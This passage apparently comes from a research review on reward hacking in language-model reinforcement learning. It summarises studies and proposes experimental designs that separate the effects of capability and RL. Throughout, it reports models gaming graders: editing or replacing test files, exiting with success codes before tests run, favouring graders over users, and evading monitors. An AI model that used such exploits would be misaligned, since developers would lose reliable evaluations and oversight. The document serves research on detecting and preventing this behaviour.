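To check whether better recall explained the rise, the researchers kept only attempts whose written reasoning correctly recalled a preference. The grader gap still grew on average, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing. This check is weaker than the probability suggests. The filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on any of the ten task sets the researchers added to their original four, and each pairing's average covered only seven or eight of the 14 sets. RL also affects which attempts recall the documents, so filtering on recall can introduce the same bias as matching models on final capability. The few remaining early attempts may be unusual in other ways.

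The gaps in the pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that the model merely became better at using the documents. Those gaps would stay near zero if the model had no preference between the two parties. Suppose a model uses what it learned from the documents in a share *a* of its attempts, and in those attempts sides with the grader over users 70% of the time. Its grader gap is *a*(0.7 − 0.3). If *a* rises from 25% to 75%, the gap rises from 10 to 30 points, although the model favours the grader no more strongly than before. If it sides equally often with users and leadership, the gap between those two stays at zero.

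Two other explanations remain open. The first is that later checkpoints may treat it as more plausible that graders care about coding style than that executives do. When asked to rate the documents' realism, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower scores for all four parties. This counts against the explanation, but the researchers call the evidence weak. The second is that a model that is better at programming might associate code more closely with graders than with users. The researchers suggest testing this by putting the grader in conflict with Python's official style guide, but have not done so.

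Højmark and colleagues conclude that increased reward-seeking is more likely than the alternatives, and the honesty results make this plausible. But even if they are right, greater capability could be part of how RL produced the increase. They expect models that understand their situation better to discover reward-seeking more readily at the same amount of RL. To separate the effects of capability and RL, they could fine-tune the early checkpoint on correct solutions until its capability catches up, then measure its grader gap again.

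Højmark and colleagues describe a related trend that Anthropic reported in its own training. Claude Fable 5's internal representations of more hackable and less hackable environments differed, and the difference grew over training. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests that the model was using the representation to earn reward, though it does not show what made the representation grow.

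### Training with the exploits blocked

A trend across checkpoints also can't show whether reward hacking came from optimization in general or from optimization against a flawed grader. Persistence and attention to scoring might develop even under a perfect grader. To separate the two causes, experimenters train a second copy of the starting model on the same tasks for just as long, but with the exploits blocked. They then test both copies with the exploits open.

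Suppose the starting model has an exploit rate of 2%, the copy trained with blocked exploits reaches 5%, and the copy trained with open exploits reaches 30%. RL against a sound grader then accounts for 3 of the 28 added points, and the grader's flaws account for the other 25, so repairing graders would remove most of the problem. If the copy trained with blocked exploits had reached 25%, repairing graders would help little.

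The control itself affects how much the model hacks. Attempts to use a blocked exploit fail, so the update makes the exploit less likely if other attempts at the same problem succeed honestly. A penalized exploit scores worse than an honest failure, so the update discourages it even when no attempt succeeds honestly. But, as Hu and colleagues warned, a penalty can teach the model to hack in ways that the monitor misses. Blocking is therefore the better control for estimating what the flaws contributed, while a penalty is more useful for testing whether a developer can safely train in an environment that they can't repair.

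Two runs with the same number of steps may not learn equally either. On hard problems, the copy with blocked exploits will often fail every attempt, and a group of attempts with identical scores produces no update. If that copy solves a problem honestly 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 72% chance of containing no success. The copy that has learned to hack gets a usable signal from far more groups. Experimenters should report how many groups produced an update in each run and include some problems that the model can solve honestly.

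Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI used such a control when they reproduced an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). The original experiment found that a model that learned to hack in Anthropic's own coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues trained open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on competitive programming problems with three working exploits, one of which ended the program with a success code before the tests could run. The control used the same RL with the exploits disabled.

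When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack at most settings. Most of them then did worse than the controls on two tests of misconduct, one about disrupting a monitoring system and one about framing a colleague, but GPT-OSS-120B hardly differed from its control. The controls all had the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, while some hacking runs had a weaker penalty or none, so only some of the comparisons isolate the effect of the exploits.

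In another version, the prompt did not mention the exploits, and the models knew of them only from synthetic documents. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model became significantly more misaligned than its control. The difference was less clear for the 7-billion-parameter model, partly because its control had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. RL without working exploits may therefore cause some misalignment, though far less than the worst hacking runs. The study compared the models on misconduct in general. Making the exploits work again for the control models and recording how often they used them would answer the question about hacking more directly.

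The length of training can undermine the control even when everything else matches. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* trained models on the same tasks with and without a loophole, such as a leaked answer in the prompt. Each model with a loophole was trained until it scored higher than the model without one. This rule makes sense for producing clear examples of hacking to detect, but it guarantees that the model with the loophole ends up with the higher reward, and it doesn't show what equal amounts of training would have done.

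Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 that the safety organization Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both models had learned to hack by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original GPT-OSS-120B to 86 points in the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than editing them.

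The study lacks a comparison with the same models after equally long RL on tasks they could not hack, so the rise from 33 to 86 points includes any effect of additional coding RL in general. The result for Kimi K2.5 is less certain because each rate came from a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one fine-tuning five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by 4 to 6 points, even though the five sets of documents largely overlapped. The documents were also about OpenAI, and there is no particular reason to expect Kimi to obey OpenAI's leadership. The measurements fit Redwood's independent impression that GPT-OSS-120B became reward-seeking faster.

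### Does RL create hacking or amplify it?

Some studies support the view that RL mostly reinforces what the starting model already does, in which case developers could predict much of the hacking by sampling that model before training. Others support the view that RL can turn rare behaviour into a dominant strategy, which would make the starting model's typical behaviour a poor guide to later hacking.

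Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran the blocked-exploit comparison with naturally occurring flaws instead of planted ones. The tasks were 250 short Python exercises from a public data set whose tests, about three per exercise, accept some wrong programs. One group of runs used these leaky tests as the grader, and the other used about a hundred stricter tests per exercise. Both groups trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for 400 steps, and everything else was also the same. Zhang registered the main predictions and methods in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing the most striking analysis afterwards.

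The leaky tests gave wrong programs an advantage. In about 12% of the groups where any attempt passed them, every passing attempt failed the stricter tests. Yet wrong programs made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from chance. On held-out exercises, models trained with the strict tests did only 0.2 points better. Zhang also sampled the untrained models and found the same wrong outputs among the programs that the leaky tests accepted. Training with the leaky tests seemed to reward errors the models already made, without introducing new ones.

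Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth. For one of them, a Llama model, the test was weak and would have missed a rise of about four points nearly two times in three. On most exercises the strict and leaky tests had no test in common, so the strict grader could reject some correct programs and accept different wrong ones. After an exhaustive audit, Zhang judged about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the strict tests to be truly wrong.

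These errors also differ from most reward hacking. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and a scan for signs of deliberate hacking found none. An error that passes the tests for one exercise does not help on the next, whereas editing a test file can work on any exercise. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) proposes that this difference may explain why studies disagree.

They begin with a theoretical result that favours the view that hacking is inherited. Suppose RL maximizes reward minus a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the starting model *π*₀. The best possible policy is then

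*π*\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*|*x*) *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*),

where *r* is 1 if the grader accepts output *y* for problem *x* and 0 otherwise. The formula multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same number, so the ratio of hacks to correct answers never changes.

The exploit rate can still rise. Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer 30% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time and a rejected answer 60% of the time. With *β* = 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of the accepted answers by about 7.4, and after rescaling the three rates become 62%, 21% and 17%. Hacks are still a quarter of the accepted answers, but their share of all attempts has roughly doubled. Counting hacks among rewarded attempts, as Zhang did, would suggest that the model inherited its hacking. Studies also need to report hacks as a share of all attempts, which would suggest here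 that RL amplified the hacking.

Actual training can depart from the formula because all problems share the same network. Making an answer more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on others. Suppose the grader accepts a particular wrong answer on a share *u* of problems, and the model's pass rate is *V* on every problem. Where the grader accepts the wrong answer, it scores 1 − *V* above average. Where the grader rejects it, it scores *V* below average. If the model gives the answer equally often everywhere, the average push is

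*u*(1 − *V*) − (1 − *u*)*V* = *u* − *V*.

An exploit that works on every problem therefore gets a positive push until the model passes everything, while one that works on a single problem in 64 gets a negative push as soon as the pass rate exceeds 1.6%. An exploit that works on 60% of problems would become more common while the pass rate is below 60% and less common afterwards, so early and late checkpoints from the same run could support opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues caution that this is only one of several influences, and that the others can be about as large.

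An experiment tested the idea with 64 multiplication problems and a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The grader always accepted one wrong answer per problem, and the experiment varied how many problems shared the same one. Before RL, these wrong answers, or hacks, made up about 13% of accepted answers. RL cut this to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one, the average after RL was 16%, but it ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, so this result doesn't clearly show amplification. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by 60 percentage points, with increases in all ten runs. When each problem had its own copy of the network, sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

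The direction of the effect sometimes changed. At the two highest learning rates, RL amplified even the wrong answers that worked on only one problem. The network had also learned the hacks in earlier training, so it did not have to discover them. Li and colleagues present their explanation of the conflicting studies as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how widely shared the exploits were in those studies. Zhang's results don't fit this hypothesis perfectly. Under it, the share of errors that work on only one exercise should have declined, but it did so in only one of three models and stayed flat in the other two.

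Still, the hypothesis agrees with much of the evidence that Li and colleagues cite. Plesner and colleagues found that random grading errors of up to 20% left performance within one point of clean training, which fits inheritance because random errors favour no particular wrong answer for long. Two other findings fit amplification. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could make training stall or collapse, and in *Countdown-Code* RL amplified a test-editing trick that worked on every problem. The number of errors a grader makes is thus a poor guide to how much RL will increase hacking. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, two repairs removed equally many errors from the grader, but the repair that removed a wrong answer shared by all problems left the model up to 38 points more accurate.

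Whether RL creates or amplifies an exploit matters less when the exploit is rare in the starting model. In the AISI reproduction, the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter Olmo models hacked only very occasionally after reading about the exploits, and RL then made hacking common. RL amplified existing behavior, but a developer who had tested the starting model with a few hundred attempts might have seen no hacking.

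Not every rare exploit takes over. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a model that had seen no examples of the exploits in fine-tuning produced only 5 exploit responses in 76,800 attempts during RL, and none of the exploits became dominant. Getting the Olmo models to hack from documents alone also required settings that encouraged more exploration. Once RL establishes an exploit, it can be hard to remove. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that, in several cases, exploits persisted longer when a model had learned them through RL than by imitating another model's outputs.

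## Varying model size and reinforcement learning together

A size sweep and a checkpoint comparison together can't measure the interaction between capability and RL. In the invented two-by-two example, they would supply only the exploit rates of 1%, 2% and 4%, and no analysis of those three could predict the 16% rate for the large model with a lot of RL. Researchers have to train and test that fourth combination.

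A factorial design tests every combination of its factors. No published study of reward hacking appears to have tested several model sizes with several amounts of RL in this way, though a few come close.

### The nearest existing experiments

Yao and colleagues tested each of four model sizes with a poor and a better reward, but they compared only finished models and did not vary the amount of RL. The better reward lowered the hacking rate by 17 percentage points in the smallest model and by 6 in the largest, so its effect measured in percentage points depended on model size. The proportional reductions were similar, at 40% and 35%.

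SimHack, a simulator Deng and colleagues built from their recorded runs, predicts when hacking will take over in a planned RL run. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model answers correctly, hacks, or does neither. At each simulated step, it samples attempts from these probabilities and then updates the probabilities for all problems, because rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues estimated the strength of these effects from ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They then predicted when hacking would begin under eight training recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model, using only samples of that model's behaviour before RL.

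SimHack's predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error from predicting with five real runs of each recipe. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the real runs. For one recipe, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never took over, in which case the study counts the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's error was 12.9%. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model take. SimHack also needed about a million attempts sampled from the larger model before RL, though one set of samples served all eight recipes.

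To test how far the simulator generalizes, Deng and colleagues changed the model size, the number of attempts per problem, the learning rate and the order of problems one at a time. Those comparisons can't show whether, for instance, extra attempts speed up hacking more in the larger model. Once the data are public, other researchers could use the recorded runs to estimate how the effect of RL differs between the two sizes, because the runs include some recipes at both sizes and measurements of hacking at every step. But both models come from a family that had already been trained with RL, and all the graders were flawed.

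*Which Loopholes Get Found?* predicts which flaw in a judge model a policy will exploit first. Before RL, the researchers measured how often the policy produced each of 14 patterns of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", and how often the judge accepted each one. They multiplied the two rates to get the pattern's exposure. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first pattern correctly in only 6 of those runs.

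The researchers could separate the two rates because they set one themselves, by fine-tuning the policy on each pattern at one of three doses, from 0.3% to 4% of the examples. They rotated the doses between runs so that the doses didn't depend on what the judge accepted. In 5 of the 12 runs, the winning pattern ranked first on neither rate alone. The researchers also tested each judge with both hard and easy problems. In 7 of 12 matched pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, and in none did it exploit the judge only on easy ones. However, every run used the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy, so the study can't show how model size changes these results.

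The two studies seem to disagree about the value of measurements made before RL. Deng and colleagues found that models with a higher initial hacking rate did not always start hacking in earnest sooner, whereas exposure predicted which pattern would come to dominate and roughly when it would take off. A likely reason is that Deng and colleagues count failed attempts to cheat, while exposure counts only what the judge would reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the models' initial rate of attempted hacking was high, but few attempts earned a reward, because many of them rewrote the tests in ways that the models' own solutions then failed. The models went back to honest solving, and around step 25 they began replacing the tests with print statements, which always pass.

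### Choosing the starting models

A full experiment could train models of three sizes against a flawed and a hardened grader, with eight repeats of each combination, for a total of 48 runs. A run of 400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step, would include 102,400 attempts, about as many as in the coding runs of Wong and colleagues.

The models should come from one family with published pretraining data, so that experimenters can search the data for examples of cheating. A small share of such examples in earlier training can determine what RL later reinforces, as in *Countdown-Code*. Few families publish this data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 releases against 24 requirements for disclosure about pretraining. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 each met 17, and two Marin models met 16. No model released with its weights but little of its training data or code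 met more than 10. The Qwen releases, from a family used in many hacking experiments, met 3 to 5. None of the 41 met the requirement on overlap between training and test data, so experimenters must check their own test tasks for it.

OLMo 2 is probably the best choice. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes base models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, their full training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Three sizes are fewer than ideal, but experimenters could also vary initial capability by using the checkpoints. For example, they could find a partly pretrained 32-billion-parameter model that solves as many problems as the finished 13-billion-parameter one. If the two hack at similar rates after reinforcement learning, the capability they share probably matters more than the number of parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offers open base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters,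 which experimenters could use to test whether the result holds in another family.

The models should also have had no RL before the experiment, since earlier RL could hide or alter the hacking under study. *From Rebound to Remedy* used Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B for this reason. Even a recent base model may show the effects of other models' RL. The later pretraining data for *Olmo 3* include reasoning written by RL-trained models such as QwQ and Gemini, so Olmo 3 could have learned to imitate their behavior.

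Using older models makes it easier to identify the cause of hacking, but the results are less relevant to commercial models. After RL without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of held-out LeetCode programming problems and Llama 3.2 3B solved 6.8%. A commercial model is far more capable and starts each new round of RL with behaviors learned in the last. *From Rebound to Remedy* also trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, which had already had RL, in the hackable environment. They ended with hacking rates of 79% and 75%, close to Llama's 79% and below Phi's 99.9%. Earlier RL evidently did not prevent hacking, but the models differ in too many ways to show whether it had any other effect. A reasonable compromise is to run the full experiment on older models, then repeat it with newer models at only the smallest and largest sizes.

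Before RL, every model should get the same short fine-tuning to teach it the task format, using examples with no cheating in them.

### Setting the RL, the graders and the tests

Experimenters can get several amounts of RL from each run by saving checkpoints at steps 0, 50, 100, 200 and 400. The step 0 checkpoint is essential for identifying differences between model sizes that existed before RL and so can't be effects of it. The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up, because if it falls over 400 steps, the checkpoint at step 100 will differ from a model whose training was planned to end there.

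The same number of attempts can have different effects depending on how experimenters divide them. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) expresses sampling compute as problems per batch × attempts per problem × update steps. All three should be the same for every model size, since Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier. The set of problems should also be the same, since training on a random fifth of the problems sped up reward hacking in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The researchers suggest that one trick for fooling a judge works on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Tan and colleagues found that repeating a small set of problems did little harm to honest learning, so measuring only honest performance could miss the faster hacking.

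A fixed training recipe may still suit some model sizes better than others. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found that, for game-playing networks, the best batch size grew by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.5 for each tenfold increase in compute, while the best learning rate changed little. Language models may behave differently, so experimenters should repeat a few runs with a larger batch to see whether the difference in reward hacking between model sizes persists.

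Using two graders, like the blocked-exploit control, separates the effect of RL in general from the effect of rewarding exploits. *From Rebound to Remedy* shows how large this difference can be. When Phi-4-mini had write access to the tests in evaluation, it hacked 99.9% of the time if it had also had that access during RL and 2.5% of the time if it had not. The figures for Llama were 78.9% and 1.9%.

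The exploits should range from easy to hard. An easy one might be a test file the model can edit, a medium one might be a solution stored elsewhere in the file system, and a hard one might be a bug in the scoring script that takes several steps to exploit. Every model should be able to use the easy exploit when told about it, and only the largest should be able to use the hard one. If all the exploits were easy, the experiment could hardly detect that greater capability makes new exploits possible. Software should log each use of an exploit, so that detection doesn't depend on the model's size.

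An additional set of runs could use the seeding method from *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. Experimenters would fine-tune models of every size to use a given exploit equally often before RL. If larger models hack more in the ordinary runs but not in the seeded ones, capability probably acts by making the exploit easier to discover. If larger models hack more in both, capability must also affect what happens after discovery.

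Each checkpoint should face the same held-out tasks in two versions, one with working exploits to measure the exploit rate and one without to measure honest skill. A further set of tasks should match difficulty to the model, so that every size starts with the same honest pass rate. *From Rebound to Remedy* provides experimental evidence that honest success affects hacking. When it limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, successful hacking began sooner in both models. On easier problems without such a limit, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, while the weaker Llama model did.

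### Giving different sizes the same amount of RL

Experimenters can equalize RL by the number of steps, the compute, the KL divergence from the starting model, or the reward gained. The reward measure needs some care, because equal gains may be easy for one model and impossible for another. Khatri and colleagues describe the progress of an RL run with a saturating curve,

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*),

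where *R* is the pass rate after an amount of compute *C*, *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, and *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. In their experiments, a much larger model had a higher ceiling than an 8-billion-parameter one and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute.

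A model has reached a share 1/(1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*) of its possible gain, and this share can be compared across sizes. Suppose *B* is 2 for both models, and the small one reaches half of its possible gain at step 200 and the large one at step 100. At step 200 the large model has reached 80% of its possible gain. The small model needs 400 steps to reach 80%.

Suppose also that each attempt by the large model costs four times as much compute, and that it needs twice as many steps to reach the same KL divergence. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the larger policy likewise diverged less in the same number of steps. With invented exploit rates, one pair of runs could then give these results:

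| Held equal | Small model | Large model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8% at step 200 | 18% at step 200 | +10 points |
| Compute | 20% at step 400 | 6% at step 100 | −14 points |
| Share of possible reward gain | 20% at step 400 | 18% at step 200 | −2 points |
| KL divergence | 8% at step 200 | 30% at step 400 | +22 points |

All four comparisons are valid, but for different questions. Comparing models after equal steps shows what happens if a developer applies an unchanged recipe to a larger model. Comparing them at equal compute shows what happens if the developer has a fixed budget. A comparison at equal shares of the possible gain helps distinguish a model that hacks more from one that learns everything faster. A comparison at equal divergence is the hardest to interpret, because learning to hack also moves the model away from its starting point.

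The main result should use equal steps and equal batches, and the other comparisons should be reported alongside it. Those comparisons require no extra training if the experimenters saved enough checkpoints. If larger models hack more under all four comparisons, the conclusion doesn't depend on how equal RL is defined. If the direction of the effect differs between comparisons, a claim such as "larger models hack more" is incomplete unless it states the definition used.

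Hacks raise the pass rate in runs with a flawed grader, so experimenters should fit the curve to the runs with the hardened grader. They can then use the resulting step numbers to choose which checkpoints to compare in the flawed-grader runs, so that the choice doesn't depend on how much each model hacked. However, the fit may be poor in a small experiment. Khatri and colleagues usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run from their fits, and the estimated ceiling still varied by about 0.02 between three identical runs, which is a fifth of the gain for a model whose pass rate can rise by only 0.10.

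### How many runs the experiment needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between exploit rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent attempts per condition. For rates of 5% and 10%, *n* is about 430.

Attempts from the same training run are not independent, because a run that happened to discover an exploit early will produce many hacks. Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole clinics or classes to a treatment. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect, as 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts from each run and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 400 attempts and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect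 is about 21, so the 400 attempts carry as much information as about 19 independent ones.

Testing each run more thoroughly therefore helps very little:

| Attempts per run | Equivalent independent attempts | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.5 | 30 |
| 400 | 19.1 | 23 |
| 4,000 | 19.9 | 22 |

Increasing the number of attempts from 400 to 4,000 reduces the number of runs needed per condition by one. At this correlation, a run can never provide more information than 20 independent attempts. Ignoring the correlation would make the results look far more certain than they are. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard error when each group has 1,000 members. Repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated, and *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing model evaluations, cites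 a similar threefold error from ignoring this.

A correlation of 0.05 may be optimistic. At an average exploit rate of 10%, it implies a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between runs. Often, though, the model hacks nearly every time in some runs and hardly at all in others. The correlation then approaches 1, and each run counts as a single observation. Distinguishing a 60% chance that hacking takes over from a 90% chance would then need about 30 runs per condition. Experimenters should estimate the correlation from a few pilot runs at the smallest model size before choosing the number of repeats.

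An interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference because it combines the errors of four rates. Suppose three combinations have an exploit rate of 5% and the large model with much RL has 10%. Detecting this 5-point interaction would take about 39 runs per combination. The 11-point interaction in the invented example would take about 7, or 8 after allowing for the extra uncertainty of so few runs, so the design above has eight repeats. These figures assume separate runs for little and much RL. Taking both measurements from the same run halves the number of training runs and usually makes the change during RL easier to measure, but the analysis has to account for the correlation between the two measurements.

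*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows how the number of models limits such a study. It tested whether post-training increases fabricated citations most where fabrication is most tempting. Even with 900 questions, the experiment's 12 checkpoints gave it only a 73% chance of detecting this interaction, which Naboulsi had specified in advance. Adding three checkpoints raised the chance to 83%. The interaction did not appear in either analysis, although fabrication rose overall from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward responsible would require changing it during training, as the two graders do here.

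Training takes far more compute than testing. Giving 400 test attempts to each of the three starting models and the 192 later checkpoints takes 78,000 attempts, fewer than one training run makes. If the runs use as much compute as those of Mahmoud and colleagues, the 16 runs of the largest model would take about 2,000 processor-days and the 16 of the smallest about 400. A group without that much compute should keep all the repeats at the smaller sizes and report the largest model's results as a tentative extension.

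### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives the predictions for the runs with the flawed grader.

| Hypothesis | Larger model, same RL | More RL, same starting model | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | Higher exploit rate, even before RL | No change | The rate rises with RL at a fixed size |
| RL alone | No change | The same rise at every size | The rate differs between sizes after the same RL |
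| Interaction | Much higher rate after much RL, little difference before it | A larger rise in larger models | The rise is the same at every size |
| Capability protective | Lower exploit rate on the same tasks | A smaller rise in larger models | Larger models hack as much or more on the same tasks |

Several of these outcomes require two rates to be equal, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that they are. Experimenters should decide beforehand the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say 5 percentage points, and treat the rates as equal only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is within that limit in either direction. They should also record their predictions before training, as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* did for ten runs. Its predictions were correct in nine of them.

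The results could differ between exploits. Greater capability might reduce editing of the test file, because a better model can earn the reward by solving the task, while RL and capability together might produce attacks on the scoring script. Averaging across exploits could cancel these effects and suggest that capability doesn't matter, so each exploit needs its own analysis.

The hardened-grader runs show how much of any rise in hacking comes from RL in general, and the tasks matched for difficulty show whether larger models hack less only because they can succeed honestly.

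### From small models to frontier models

Results from small open models are most likely to carry over when they concern how RL works. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern of exploitation at all three model sizes, which is evidence that hacking a weak grader was not peculiar to small models in their setting. SimHack's predictions for a model nearly seven times the size of its reference model also suggest that some of the dynamics are shared across model sizes.

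Exploit rates themselves are much less likely to carry over. Khatri and colleagues could predict the pass rate in the later part of an RL run from its first half, but a smooth pass-rate curve doesn't show whether the model will later find a new exploit. In the traffic simulation of Pan and colleagues, little in the behavior of small networks suggested that larger ones would park the car on the ramp. Small experiments also use less RL. An exploit with a starting probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing in 102,400 attempts, but a 99.5% chance in the 5.3 million attempts of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. A small experiment could therefore miss an exploit that would almost certainly appear in production training.

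Outsiders can't run the experiment on frontier models. Çağatan and Zhao trained small open models because the proprietary recipes behind frontier models made it impossible to isolate the effect of optimizing a reward. Developers have the recipes, the graders and the checkpoints from before RL. Whenever they release a new model, they already have two of the four combinations, the old base model with the old RL and the new base model with the new RL. To complete the set, they would need two crossed runs, training the old base model with the new RL and the new base model with the old RL. Shortened runs would be enough if the developer compares all four models at the same step. One run of each combination would give only suggestive results, so the developer should repeat the crossed runs with smaller models from the same two generations.

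A developer could also measure exposure before each major run. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, this took 4,000 samples from the starting model, equal to about 5% of the responses in one training run, plus a test of how often the judge accepted each known trick. This audit covers only known tricks, and the researchers warn that larger models may find others. The developer could still record a prediction for the next model and compare it with what happens. If the predictions repeatedly fail as models grow, the developer would have reason not to rely on tests of smaller models.

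In the crossed runs, the new RL tasks may be so hard for the old base model that it fails before reaching any exploit, which would make its RL look harmless. The developer should therefore include tasks that both base models can attempt, and report how often each model gets far enough to cheat.
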